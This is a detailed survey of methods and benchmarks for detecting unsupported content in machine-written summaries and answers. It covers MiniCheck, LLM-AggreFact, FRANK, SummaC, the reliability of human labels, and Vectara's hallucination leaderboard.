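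Simpler ways of using GPT-4 did not work as well. When the developers prompted it directly to write supporting and non-supporting texts, or to add errors to correct summaries, the models trained on its output did not learn to combine facts across sentences.

### What LLM-AggreFact contains

To test MiniCheck, its developers combined ten datasets with human labels into LLM-AggreFact. They left out datasets with artificial errors, since they wanted to measure how well checkers detect real ones. The collection's maintainers later added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, as they explain in LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. The test data now has this composition:

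| Text to be checked | Datasets | Claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | AggreFact-CNN, AggreFact-XSum | 1,116 | 30% |
| Summaries of interviews and council meetings | Two parts of TofuEval | 1,498 | 21% |
| Answers by language models and search engines | ClaimVerify, LFQA, ExpertQA, REVEAL, FactCheck-GPT | 9,977 | 43% |
| Wikipedia sentences and the pages they cite | WiCE | 358 | 69% |
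| Text generated from supplied documents | RAGTruth | 16,371 | 8% |

A "claim" is usually one sentence, but in AggreFact-CNN it is a whole summary of about 58 words. The overall score is the unweighted mean of the balanced accuracies on the datasets. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported summaries, so catching one more of them raises the overall score by 0.08 points, about 22 times as much as catching one more unsupported claim in RAGTruth. Some of the human labels are wrong.

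On the original ten datasets, MiniCheck came close to GPT-4 at a small fraction of the cost:

| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, zero-shot | 60 million | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck | 770 million | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Not published | 74.1% | $165 |
| GPT-4 | Not published | 75.3% | $107 |

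Model size explains only part of MiniCheck's improvement over AlignScore. Further training AlignScore's model on MiniCheck's 14,000 constructed examples raised its accuracy from 70.4% to 72.7%. Without those examples, the accuracy of MiniCheck's Flan-T5 version fell to 59.9%.

Part of that fall has to do with the fixed threshold, usually 0.5, that all the checkers in the table used on every dataset. With a threshold chosen for each dataset from labelled examples, MiniCheck reached 75.1% with the constructed data and 69.1% without it, a difference of 6 points instead of almost 15. The learned version of SummaC gained much more from this tuning than MiniCheck did, rising from 62.1% to 71.3%.

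The developers also tried splitting each claim into separate facts before checking it. This barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4 points, while multiplying the cost by two to four. On AggreFact-CNN, where claims are longer, splitting raised GPT-4's accuracy from 66.7% to 70.1% and AlignScore's from 52.4% to 65.6%, but lowered MiniCheck's from 69.9% to 65.9%.

### Marking the unsupported words

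MiniCheck gives one verdict per claim, but a person correcting a summary also needs to know which words are wrong. Kryściński and colleagues had already trained a version of FactCC to mark the suspect words and the relevant part of the article. With these marks, crowdworkers checked sentences 21% faster. Their agreement beyond chance rose from 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low.

Human annotators marked the unsupported passages in RAGTruth's texts, which made it possible to train such detectors on real errors. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts 13,277 of these passages in 17,790 texts. Half are no longer than five tokens, so a single score for a whole text does little to locate them.

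*LettuceDetect* (2025) presents a detector trained on RAGTruth. It uses ModernBERT, a relative of BERT that can process long texts, to classify every token of an answer as supported or unsupported, and marks neighbouring unsupported tokens as one passage. RAGTruth is in English, so versions for other languages need new data. For Danish and Icelandic, *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) had a language model write answers with marked hallucinations, so the errors are again constructed.

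A detector trained on one dataset may not work well on another. *RAGognizer* (2026) compares LettuceDetect with a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck on four sets of answers to questions. The scores are AUC for whole answers:

| Test set | LettuceDetect | MiniCheck-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 91.9 | 63.1 |
| RAGognize | 65.8 | 83.5 |
| HaluEval | 77.0 | 81.4 |
| HDM-Bench | 60.9 | 71.7 |

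LettuceDetect did far better on the dataset it was trained on and worse on the other three. HHEM, the checker behind Vectara's leaderboard, did worse than MiniCheck on every dataset except RAGTruth. None of these tests used summaries, but the pattern resembles the losses that Gekhman and colleagues found on XSum.

*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how strongly the source influences each generated token inside a language model. A token is suspect if it would be much the same without the source. This idea is close to selecting words by mutual information. The source can also support a word indirectly, through earlier words, so the method tracks its influence on those too. It then smooths the results because hallucinated tokens tend to occur together. In RAGTruth, 90% of the tokens that follow an unsupported one are also unsupported, compared with 0.6% of those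 that follow a supported one.

### Small checkers and large models in 2026

Developers still build checkers from constructed data, but they now mostly use language models to write and verify the examples. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which was trained on data generated by Llama 3.1 405B, led the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard for a time. *FISCAL* (2025) trains MiniCheck-7B further on constructed financial claims and keeps only examples on which its LLM judges agree. *InFi-Check* (2026) links each sentence in its 15,660 training examples to the source sentences that support it, so a checker can learn to identify the type of error as well as detect it. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trains a small model to write a few steps of reasoning before it answers yes or no.

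Training matters a great deal for models of this size. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 48.5 out of 100 on AggreFact-CNN when prompted without examples, while the 405-billion-parameter version scored 77.7.

By November 2026, a new kind of model held the top places on the leaderboard. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes these "decision models", which take text and a question and return probabilities instead of a written answer. They handle many kinds of classification, including claim checking. Jev, the first of them, costs $0.042 per million input tokens. At that price, 13,000 checks against sources of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $0.55, so specialised checkers are no longer the only cheap option. Cloudflare's rival model, Clef, comes in versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters, according to *20 alternatives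 à Jev* (Le Fil IA, 2026).

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report the leaderboard's scores as of 15 November. The best published model, nimble-v4-max, has 27 billion parameters and averaged 79.5% over the eleven datasets, while a 9-billion-parameter version of nimble averaged 77.8%. Hobbs and Hinson also prompted a large, unnamed frontier model on a sample of 2,992 claims, and it scored 79.6%. Their commercial checking system, which combines this model with two decision models, scored only 0.4 points higher than the frontier model alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

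The scores on the original ten datasets allow a comparison with 2024:

| Data | MiniCheck (2024) | GPT-4 (2024) | nimble-v4-max (2026) | Frontier model (2026, sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 69.9% | 66.7% | 67.6% | 75.0% |
| AggreFact-XSum | 74.3% | 76.5% | 78.6% | 76.5% |
| Interviews | 73.6% | 71.4% | 73.3% | 76.8% |
| Council meetings | 77.3% | 79.9% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| Average of the other six | 75.3% | 76.3% | 80.3% | 79.5% |
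| **Average of all ten** | **74.7%** | **75.3%** | **78.4%** | **78.7%** |

Small trained models therefore still rival prompted large ones on average, although the best of them is now about 35 times the size of MiniCheck. Checkers have improved more slowly on summaries than on other text. nimble-v4-max is less than two points ahead of MiniCheck on the four summary datasets together, and it is behind on AggreFact-CNN. The frontier model's lead there is suggestive but uncertain, because the test has so few unsupported summaries.

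Checkers with similar averages can also make different mistakes. On the sample, the better of the two decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested passed 89.5% of supported claims and caught 67.8% of unsupported ones. The frontier model passed 79.7% and caught 79.5%, so it would miss fewer hallucinations but raise more false alarms. Some of this difference may come from the threshold, which was 0.5 for both. Raising it for the decision model would catch more errors but also reject more correct claims.

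The decision model caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries in AggreFact-CNN, while Hobbs and Hinson's combined system caught 33. The combined system was right about 15 summaries that the decision model had misjudged, in eight cases because it checked the summary one sentence at a time and so isolated a single wrong detail.

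## FRANK and the testing of metrics against human judgement

Some researchers have found that question answering detects unsupported content best, and others that entailment does, but they had often tested their metrics on different summaries. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, therefore collected human judgements to serve as a common test. FRANK contains 2,250 summaries of 500 articles, 250 from CNN/DailyMail and 250 from XSum. Five summarisers produced the 1,250 CNN/DailyMail summaries. The 1,000 XSum summaries come from the four systems in the XSum study by Maynez and colleagues.

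### Seven kinds of error

FRANK's annotators judged each summary sentence and classified any errors they found. Pagnoni and colleagues explain the classes with a short text about vaccines. In it, the US regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. Scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA, identify possible vaccines and then run successful trials. The text adds that scientists think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready "this year", although trials have begun.

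| Where the error lies | Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within one statement | Relation | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." |
| | Entity | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." |
| | Circumstance | "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014." |
| Between statements | Coreference | "They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely", with no earlier mention of scientists |
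| | Link | Scientists "show successful human trials, then sequence the DNA of the virus" |
| Impossible to check against the source | Out of article | "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." |
| | Grammar | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

An out-of-article error is what Maynez and colleagues call an extrinsic hallucination.

Three crowdworkers judged each sentence. They had to score at least 85% on a qualifying test, and Pagnoni and colleagues planted false sentences in the task to catch careless work. Agreement between annotators is usually reported as a coefficient that corrects for chance:

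κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two people who each call 90% of sentences correct would agree on 82% by chance alone, so if they agree on 91%, κ is only 0.5. In FRANK, κ was 0.58 for whether a sentence contained an error. It was 0.39 for the kind of error, even when all three workers agreed that there was one.

The majority verdict was more reliable than these figures suggest. On 201 sentences, its agreement with an expert was 0.86, probably because one worker's mistake rarely changes a majority. Workers were most likely to miss coreference errors. When two workers marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third saw no error at all in about 70% of cases. Someone who has just read the article knows who "they" refers to in the summary, and may not notice that the summary never mentions those people.

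By majority vote, 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries contained an error. A majority vote on the XSum study's own annotations gives a similar rate for XSum, about 90%. The CNN/DailyMail rate ranged from 24% for BART to 75% for a basic encoder-decoder model without pretraining. The most common errors were entity and coreference errors on CNN/DailyMail, and out-of-article and entity errors on XSum.

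### Why pooling summaries inflates a correlation

The large difference between the two datasets is a problem for anyone who tests a metric on both at once. In this invented example, people and a metric each score eight summaries from 0 to 10:

| Summary | Dataset | Human score | Metric score | Human score minus dataset average | Metric score minus dataset average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | CNN/DailyMail | 8 | 7 | −1 | −1 |
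| B | CNN/DailyMail | 10 | 7 | +1 | −1 |
| C | CNN/DailyMail | 8 | 9 | −1 | +1 |
| D | CNN/DailyMail | 10 | 9 | +1 | +1 |
| E | XSum | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| F | XSum | 2 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| G | XSum | 0 | 3 | −1 | +1 |
| H | XSum | 2 | 3 | +1 | +1 |

Within each dataset, the metric is useless for ranking summaries. It gives A and B the same score although people prefer B, and it scores C above B although people do not. Yet its Pearson correlation with human scores over all eight summaries is 0.92, because both people and the metric score the CNN/DailyMail summaries higher. A program that only identified each summary's dataset would have an even higher correlation.

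Partial correlation removes this effect. Let M be the metric's score and H the human score. Pagnoni and colleagues subtract from each the average for summaries by the same system on the same dataset, then correlate what is left:

ΔM = M − average M for that system and dataset

ΔH = H − average H for that system and dataset

partial correlation = correlation(ΔM, ΔH)

In the example, the last two columns contain these differences, and their correlation is 0.

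The correction also ignores a metric's ability to rank systems, such as by rightly scoring BART above a weaker summariser. Partial correlation is therefore more useful for finding the bad summaries in one system's output than for choosing between systems.

After the correction, every metric that Pagnoni and colleagues tested had a low correlation with human judgement:

| Metric | Pearson, all | Pearson, CNN/DailyMail | Pearson, XSum | Spearman, all |
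|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (precision) | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| FactCC | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| DAE | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| QAGS | 0.06 | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| FEQA | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

BERTScore does better here than in the XSum study partly because Pagnoni and colleagues compared each summary with the article instead of the reference summary. Its correlation of 0.27 still accounts for only about 7% of the variation in human scores.

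The test put two of the metrics at a disadvantage. DAE could process only 128 tokens of article and summary combined, which left out most of a CNN/DailyMail article. QAGS used 10 questions per summary instead of 20, but that explains only part of the drop in its correlation with human judgement on CNN/DailyMail, from 0.545 in its developers' own tests to 0.13 here. Pooling summaries from different systems did not inflate the original figure, because all the CNN/DailyMail summaries in that test came from one system.

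Fabbri and colleagues later calculated correlations on FRANK separately for each of the two datasets, but pooled the systems. With this method, DAE's correlation on CNN/DailyMail was 0.50, twice the corrected figure, although they may also have given DAE more of each article.

### Which errors each metric detects

To find out which errors each metric detects, Pagnoni and colleagues left out one group of errors at a time and recalculated the metric's partial correlation with human judgement. If the correlation fell sharply, it had depended on the metric detecting those errors.

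ROUGE-L and BERTScore responded mainly to content that cannot be checked against the source, such as out-of-article errors, which tend to bring in new words. ROUGE-L was negatively correlated with errors within one statement, where the words are often right but their relation is wrong. FactCC was the best metric for these errors, which resemble the swapped names and numbers in its training data. It detected almost none of the errors between statements, so training on swapped pronouns had not taught it to follow references between sentences. DAE was the best metric for errors between statements, while both question-based metrics were negatively correlated with them. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that the question-answering models had learned mostly from questions about entities.

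An alternative to classifying real errors is to plant them. Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, set five conditions that a factuality metric should meet:

- **Boundedness:** scores lie between that of an unrelated summary and that of the reference.
- **Sensitivity:** the score falls as the number of errors rises.
- **Robustness:** this holds for different kinds of error.
- **Generality:** the metric meets the other conditions on different kinds of text.
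- **Human correlation:** the score agrees with human judgement.

They inserted one, two or three errors into reference summaries from XSum, CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum, a collection of written conversations. On XSum, FEQA's average score fell from 27.9 for the unaltered references to 15.8 after three wrong entities, but only to 26.1 after three errors of other kinds. ROUGE-1, calculated against the source, rose slightly as these other errors accumulated, so it failed the sensitivity condition.

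Gabriel and colleagues measured sensitivity by correlating the number of planted errors with the average score at each of the three levels. Any steady decline, even a tiny one, gives a correlation near −1, so a metric can pass this test while barely responding to errors. FEQA got −1.00 for both groups of errors, although its score hardly changed for one of them.

The metrics were then tested against annotated errors in 250 XSum and 250 SAMSum summaries written by T5 models. No metric's correlation with these errors was stronger than −0.17, and FEQA's was 0.04 on XSum and −0.03 on SAMSum. Testing on planted errors can therefore expose a bad metric with little effort, but success on them is poor evidence that a metric will detect a summariser's own errors.

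### Question answering and entailment on the SummaC benchmark

FRANK is also one of the six datasets in the SummaC benchmark, which Laban and colleagues assembled to test the metric of the same name. They reduced every dataset to a yes-or-no label, by different rules:

| Dataset | Test summaries | Labelled consistent | Condition for "consistent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm (Falke and colleagues) | 400 | 49.8% | The correct sentence in a pair |
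| XSumFaith (the XSum study) | 1,250 | 10.2% | No hallucination of either kind |
| Polytope | 634 | 6.6% | None of five "accuracy" errors |
| FactCC | 503 | 85.0% | Judged consistent by the researchers |
| SummEval | 850 | 90.6% | Full marks from all three annotators |
| FRANK | 1,575 | 33.2% | No error according to the majority |

Fabbri and colleagues changed some of this benchmark's labels, then used it to compare QAFactEval with entailment metrics. The table gives balanced accuracy. "Sentence NLI" is a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI. It takes the best-matching source sentence for each summary sentence. The last column combines QAFactEval with the learned version of SummaC.

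| Dataset | QuestEval | SummaC, learned | Sentence NLI | QAFactEval | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 59.4 | 60.8 | 67.6 | 75.1 | 78.1 |
| XSumFaith | 61.9 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Polytope | 73.1 | 76.0 | 77.3 | 79.8 | 83.7 |
| FactCC | 66.5 | 88.1 | 89.8 | 84.1 | 89.3 |
| SummEval | 68.4 | 78.1 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| FRANK | 79.8 | 81.6 | 79.6 | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| **Average** | **68.2** | **74.3** | **75.7** | **77.8** | **79.5** |

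QAFactEval beats sentence NLI on five of the six datasets, but its average lead is only 2.1 points, and would be 1.0 point without CoGenSumm. That dataset could reasonably be left out, since Falke and colleagues designed it for ranking pairs of sentences, not for judging sentences separately. But without the FactCC dataset, the lead would be 3.6 points.

The combined metric processes QAFactEval's answer scores the same way the learned version of SummaC processes entailment scores, and a further trained layer weighs the two results. Fabbri and colleagues reached the 79.5 average by training the combined metric separately on each dataset's labelled validation data. When they trained it on FactCC's artificial errors instead, the average was 78.3, only half a point above QAFactEval alone. Training either metric alone on the labelled data brought no improvement, so the gain seems to come from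 combining them.

No metric was best on every dataset. DocNLI, an entailment model trained on whole documents, had the highest score of any metric on Polytope (84.7) but the lowest on CoGenSumm (49.6, no better than guessing).

### How labels and thresholds change the ranking

Polytope's annotators had marked eight kinds of fault, including leaving out important content and adding unimportant content. Laban and colleagues counted both as inconsistent. Fabbri and colleagues pointed out that most of these summaries copy from the source and are faithful to it, so they relabelled them as consistent. This fits the definition of faithfulness better, and it changed the results completely:

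| | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share labelled consistent | 6.6% | 87.2% |
| QuestEval | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| SummaC, learned | 62.7 | 76.0 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 62.0 | 81.5 |

With the original labels, QuestEval led both versions of SummaC by more than seven points. It had an advantage because the questions it draws from the source penalise omissions. With the new labels, it came last of the three.

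Some metrics scored differently in different tests even when the labels were the same. The zero-shot version of SummaC scored 70.4 on CoGenSumm in Laban and colleagues' tests and 59.6 in Fabbri and colleagues'. DAE's score on FRANK rose from 61.7 to 81.0. Different versions or settings of the metrics probably caused these changes. Because rerunning a metric can change its score by 10 or 20 points, a two-point difference between metrics is weak evidence that one is better.

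Both studies chose a separate threshold for each metric on each dataset. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* that the best threshold was higher for CNN/DailyMail than for XSum with every metric they examined. XSum summaries use more new wording, so even faithful ones get lower scores, and a threshold that suits one dataset will accept or reject too many summaries from the other.

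Tang and colleagues also tried a single threshold per metric. These are the balanced accuracies on CNN/DailyMail summaries by BART, PEGASUS and T5:

| Metric | Separate thresholds | Single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC, learned | 70.3 | 61.0 |
| QuestEval | 63.7 | 70.2 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 63.3 | 64.0 |
| QAFactEval | 61.6 | 67.8 |
| DAE | 59.4 | 65.4 |

The learned version of SummaC fell from first place to last. Most of the other metrics improved, perhaps because thresholds chosen from a few labelled summaries are unreliable. The test is small, with margins of error of three to four points, and QuestEval's lead over the other metrics in the table was not statistically significant.

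AUC avoids the choice of threshold, because it depends only on how a metric ranks the texts. *TRUE* uses it to compare metrics on its datasets of summaries, dialogue, fact-checking claims and paraphrases. An 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained for NLI averaged 81.5 and the zero-shot version of SummaC 81.4. Q², a question-based metric that also uses 11-billion-parameter T5 models, averaged 80.7. (These averages leave out two fact-checking datasets that overlap with SummaC's training data.)

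On the five summarisation datasets alone, the NLI model averaged 82.7 and Q² 77.9. Nearly all of this gap comes from the two sets of XSum summaries. Q² did better on paraphrases and on two of the three dialogue datasets. Entailment therefore scored higher than question answering on summaries here, whereas question answering scored higher on the SummaC benchmark. The models behind the metrics also differed, so neither result shows which method is better.

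Averaging the three metrics' scores raised the AUC to 86.0. In 85% of the cases where the average corrected a mistake, only one of the three metrics had been wrong.

### Newer summarisers are harder to check

A benchmark can also mislead because its summaries are out of date. Tang and colleagues combined nine labelled datasets into AggreFact and divided the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. About 70% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries in the test data came from the oldest group, which includes the pointer-generator. The table gives balanced accuracy on CNN/DailyMail, with separate thresholds:

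| Metric | Oldest systems | Early Transformers | BART, PEGASUS and T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 |
| SummaC, learned | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 |
| ChatGPT, asked for yes or no | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 |
| DAE | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 |

QAFactEval leads QuestEval by 15 points on the oldest systems but trails it by two on the newest. Its apparent improvement over QuestEval thus came mostly from summaries by systems no longer in use. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to obvious faults in the older output, such as repetition. Pagnoni and colleagues had already found that FactCC, DAE and QAGS all did better on CNN/DailyMail summaries by models without pretraining than on those by pretrained models.

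The pattern does not hold for XSum, where QAFactEval scored 60.5 on the oldest systems and 65.9 on the newest. When each metric had a single threshold, DAE was significantly better than the others on the newest XSum summaries, but its training data gave it an advantage because it included annotations from the XSum study.

Even AggreFact's newest group of summaries is now dated, because it contains none by large language models. *FaithBench* later supplied those. The group has 1,117 test summaries, almost exactly the number of news summaries in LLM-AggreFact, so the leaderboard's news summaries probably come from it. If so, checkers in 2026 are still ranked partly on how well they detect errors made by BART, PEGASUS and T5.

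### How reliable the human labels are

All these comparisons treat the human label as correct. In the QAGS data, agreement among Wang and colleagues' crowdworkers, measured with Krippendorff's alpha to correct for chance, was 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.34 on XSum.

Noisy labels lower the correlation that even a perfect metric could reach. One can estimate the limit from the agreement a between single annotators, using a standard formula for the reliability of three combined judgements:

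reliability = 3a ÷ (1 + 2a)

highest possible correlation ≈ √reliability

This gives about 0.87 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.78 for XSum. These figures are rough because Wang and colleagues combined the judgements by majority vote instead of averaging them. But QAGS had a correlation of 0.175 on XSum, so disagreement among the annotators cannot be the main reason for its poor result there.

Separate teams also label the same summaries differently. When Tang and colleagues merged their nine datasets, they found 100 summaries with conflicting labels, 98 of which were in both FRANK and the XSum study. If all of FRANK's XSum summaries were also in the earlier annotations, the two teams gave opposite labels to about one in ten of them. Tang and colleagues resolved the conflicts themselves.

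Wrong labels are most common where metrics seem to fail. *TRUE* reports a check of 80 texts that its three best metrics all seemed to misjudge. Of these, 35 had the wrong label, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100. As metrics improve, annotators' errors will therefore account for a growing share of the metrics' apparent mistakes.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, measured this more carefully on four of *TRUE*'s datasets. Four language models, each with four prompts, labelled 160 texts per dataset. Two of the researchers then judged every text on which the models' combined verdict differed from the original label, without seeing either. On summaries from the XSum study, the models disagreed with 39.4% of the labels, and the researchers found 16.9% of all the labels wrong, so they sided with the models in about 43% of the disagreements. Across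 all four datasets, they sided with the models in about 46%.

The true error rates could be higher, because Nahum and colleagues did not re-examine labels the models accepted. When the models' confidence exceeded 95%, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, report much stronger support for the models. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check the QAGS summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and the SummEval summaries. Two adjudicators then reviewed all 41 disputed cases from QAGS and the first 100 of 242 from SummEval. When both models disagreed with the label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases on QAGS and 87% on SummEval. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

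| Both models' verdict | Original label | Adjudicators agreed with the models, QAGS | Adjudicators agreed with the models, SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | Consistent | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| Consistent | Hallucinated | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |
| **Total** | | **15 of 21** | **55 of 63** |

The procedure favoured the models. The adjudicators, two of the paper's authors, saw the original label, each model's explanation and the words it had marked as unsupported, but not the original annotators' reasons. They also had no shared definition of hallucination. If they could not agree, the final label was decided by a majority of five votes, one each from the original label, the two adjudicators and the two models. The models' label therefore always won when the two models agreed and the adjudicators were split.

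The counts suggest that the explanations influenced the adjudicators, who accepted 43 of the 44 joint verdicts of "hallucinated", each of which came with a suspect phrase, but only 27 of the 40 joint verdicts of "consistent". However, the models may have been right more often when they found a fault, since annotators can easily overlook one. A blind review like Nahum and colleagues' could distinguish between these two possibilities. Their lower figures do not prove that seeing the explanations caused the difference, because their study used older models and mostly different data.

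Similar work on LLM-AggreFact suggests that its labels should also be used with care. *Verifying the Verifiers* examined 1,749 examples from LLM-AggreFact's 11 datasets and three others, with about equal numbers of supported and unsupported statements. Language models first picked out 344 examples where at least one model had disagreed with the label and given a plausible argument. Pairs of researchers then read the arguments and classified 117 of these examples as mislabelled, 159 as ambiguous and 68 as mistakes by the model.

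AggreFact-CNN changed most. The number of unsupported summaries fell from 47 to 21, the number of supported ones rose from 47 to 62, and 12 were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the judgement depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname of Manchester United. In AggreFact-XSum, the number of unsupported summaries fell only from 50 to 49.

Errors on this scale could badly distort LLM-AggreFact's scores, because even a few wrong labels do a lot of damage when unsupported summaries are as rare as they are in its AggreFact-CNN data. Suppose 900 of 1,000 summaries are really supported, and annotators mislabel 5% of each kind:

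| | Labelled supported | Labelled unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Really supported | 855 | 45 |
| Really unsupported | 5 | 95 |

A perfect metric would pass 855 of the 860 summaries labelled supported but flag only 95 of the 140 labelled unsupported, so its balanced accuracy would be 83.6%. The slow progress on AggreFact-CNN may therefore be partly due to errors in the labels.

Correcting the labels and removing ambiguous cases also changed the ranking in *Verifying the Verifiers*. MiniCheck-7B fell from second to fifth of nine models, behind OpenAI's o1 and two open reasoning models that it had previously beaten. The ranking excluded the four models that had flagged the labels, but the corrections could still favour models that reason in similar ways, because only labels that a language model had disputed could change. The researchers also warn against applying their overall rate of 16% mislabelled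 or ambiguous examples to the full datasets, since they had filtered and balanced the sample.

Many disagreements still come from checker errors. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) classifies a checker's mistakes on LLM-AggreFact. The most common was being misled by shared words (5.3% of all examples), followed by failing to combine evidence (4.6%). *Verify with Caution* (2025) studies the errors of factuality metrics on the same collection. It assumes the human labels are accurate, acknowledges that this could affect its results, and suggests using a strong metric to find doubtful labels for people to review.

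## Vectara, FACTS Grounding and the scoring of current language models

Leaderboards use factuality metrics to rank summarisation models, so a metric's mistakes affect every published rate. Vectara's leaderboard uses a small trained checker, while Google's FACTS Grounding uses large language models as judges. Comparisons with human labels show that both make many mistakes.

### How Vectara's leaderboard works

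Vectara sells systems for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a company's documents and a language model answers from the passages it finds. The model has to condense these passages without adding to them. Vectara's *Cut the Bull Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* therefore treats a model's accuracy at summarising as an indicator of the whole system's accuracy when the search finds the right text.

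The leaderboard dates from 2023. Vectara describes the current procedure in three steps:

1. Every model receives the same private set of articles, with the same prompt.
2. A checker called HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) compares each summary with its article and returns a score from 0 to 1.
3. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

The prompt instructs the model to use only the information in the passage, to infer nothing, and to keep the summary within 20% of the original length. If a model cannot summarise a text, it should reply with a fixed sentence. Vectara counts these refusals separately:

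hallucination rate = summaries that score below 0.5 ÷ articles summarised

answer rate = articles summarised ÷ all articles

Suppose a model hallucinates in 2% of its summaries of 800 easy articles and 20% of its summaries of 200 hard ones. If it summarises them all, its hallucination rate is 56 ÷ 1,000 = 5.6%. If it refuses the hard ones, its hallucination rate falls to 16 ÷ 800 = 2.0%, but its answer rate falls to 80%. Vectara's list of the 25 best models left out any model with an answer rate below 95%.

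HHEM is a trained classifier, like FactCC and MiniCheck. Its public version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has only 110 million parameters. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that its training data included part of RAGTruth, but Vectara keeps the other details confidential. The current leaderboard uses a commercial version, which is HHEM-2.3 according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*.

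Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* argues that LLM judges are slow and expensive, and that a judge may share the faults of a similar model it is assessing. A small classifier avoids the cost but has faults of its own. Outsiders also cannot repeat the scoring, because the articles and the commercial checker are private.

Vectara sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and it offers both at the end of its announcement of the new leaderboard. The company therefore benefits if customers believe that hallucinations are common and that HHEM detects them well. However, its researchers helped write two studies that document HHEM's weaknesses.

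### From 1,000 short articles to 7,700 longer ones

The original leaderboard used about 1,000 articles. Their median length was about 217 words, and a quarter had no more than 42. Bao and colleagues list the articles' sources, which include the XSum study, FRANK, SummEval and Polytope. Some passages were designed to mislead a model by placing two unrelated subjects side by side. One mentions "Hourglass", a song by the electronic duo Disclosure, and then *Hourglass*, an album by James Taylor. GPT-4o wrote that the song was on Taylor's album.

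By 2025, the best models' scores were too close together to rank them reliably. On Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* of August 2025, scored by HHEM-2.1, the lowest hallucination rate was 0.6%, or about six summaries in 1,000. Four more flagged summaries per 1,000 would have raised it to 1.0%, so chance or a few HHEM errors could have changed the ranking.

Later that year, Vectara replaced the articles with 7,731 new ones of up to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. They cover ten subject areas, including law, medicine and finance. Vectara classes about half of them as complex. One example is a technical manual's account of how a chip's pin settings determine how it starts up.

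Rates on the new set were much higher. When the set launched, shortly after the release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. Several of these models reason before they answer. Their rates may be higher because they draw more inferences, which the prompt forbids, but Vectara reports no test of this explanation.

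Vectara had changed the articles, the prompt and the version of HHEM, so the increase does not mean that models became less faithful. Measured hallucination rates were higher for longer and more complex articles, as one would expect if these are harder to summarise. They may also be harder for HHEM to check, since other metrics had trouble with long sources. Vectara's announcement includes no human labels that could separate the two effects.

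A checker's errors can distort a rate in either direction:

measured rate = true rate × share of hallucinated summaries flagged + (1 − true rate) × share of faithful summaries flagged

Suppose a checker flags 70% of hallucinated summaries and 5% of faithful ones. A model with a true hallucination rate of 1% would have a measured rate of 5.7%, and one with a true rate of 10% would have a measured rate of 11.5%. The models would still be ranked correctly, but a tenfold difference would look like a twofold one. If the checker also raised more false alarms for models that reword their sources more, the ranking could be wrong too.

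### FaithBench and the summaries that divide detectors

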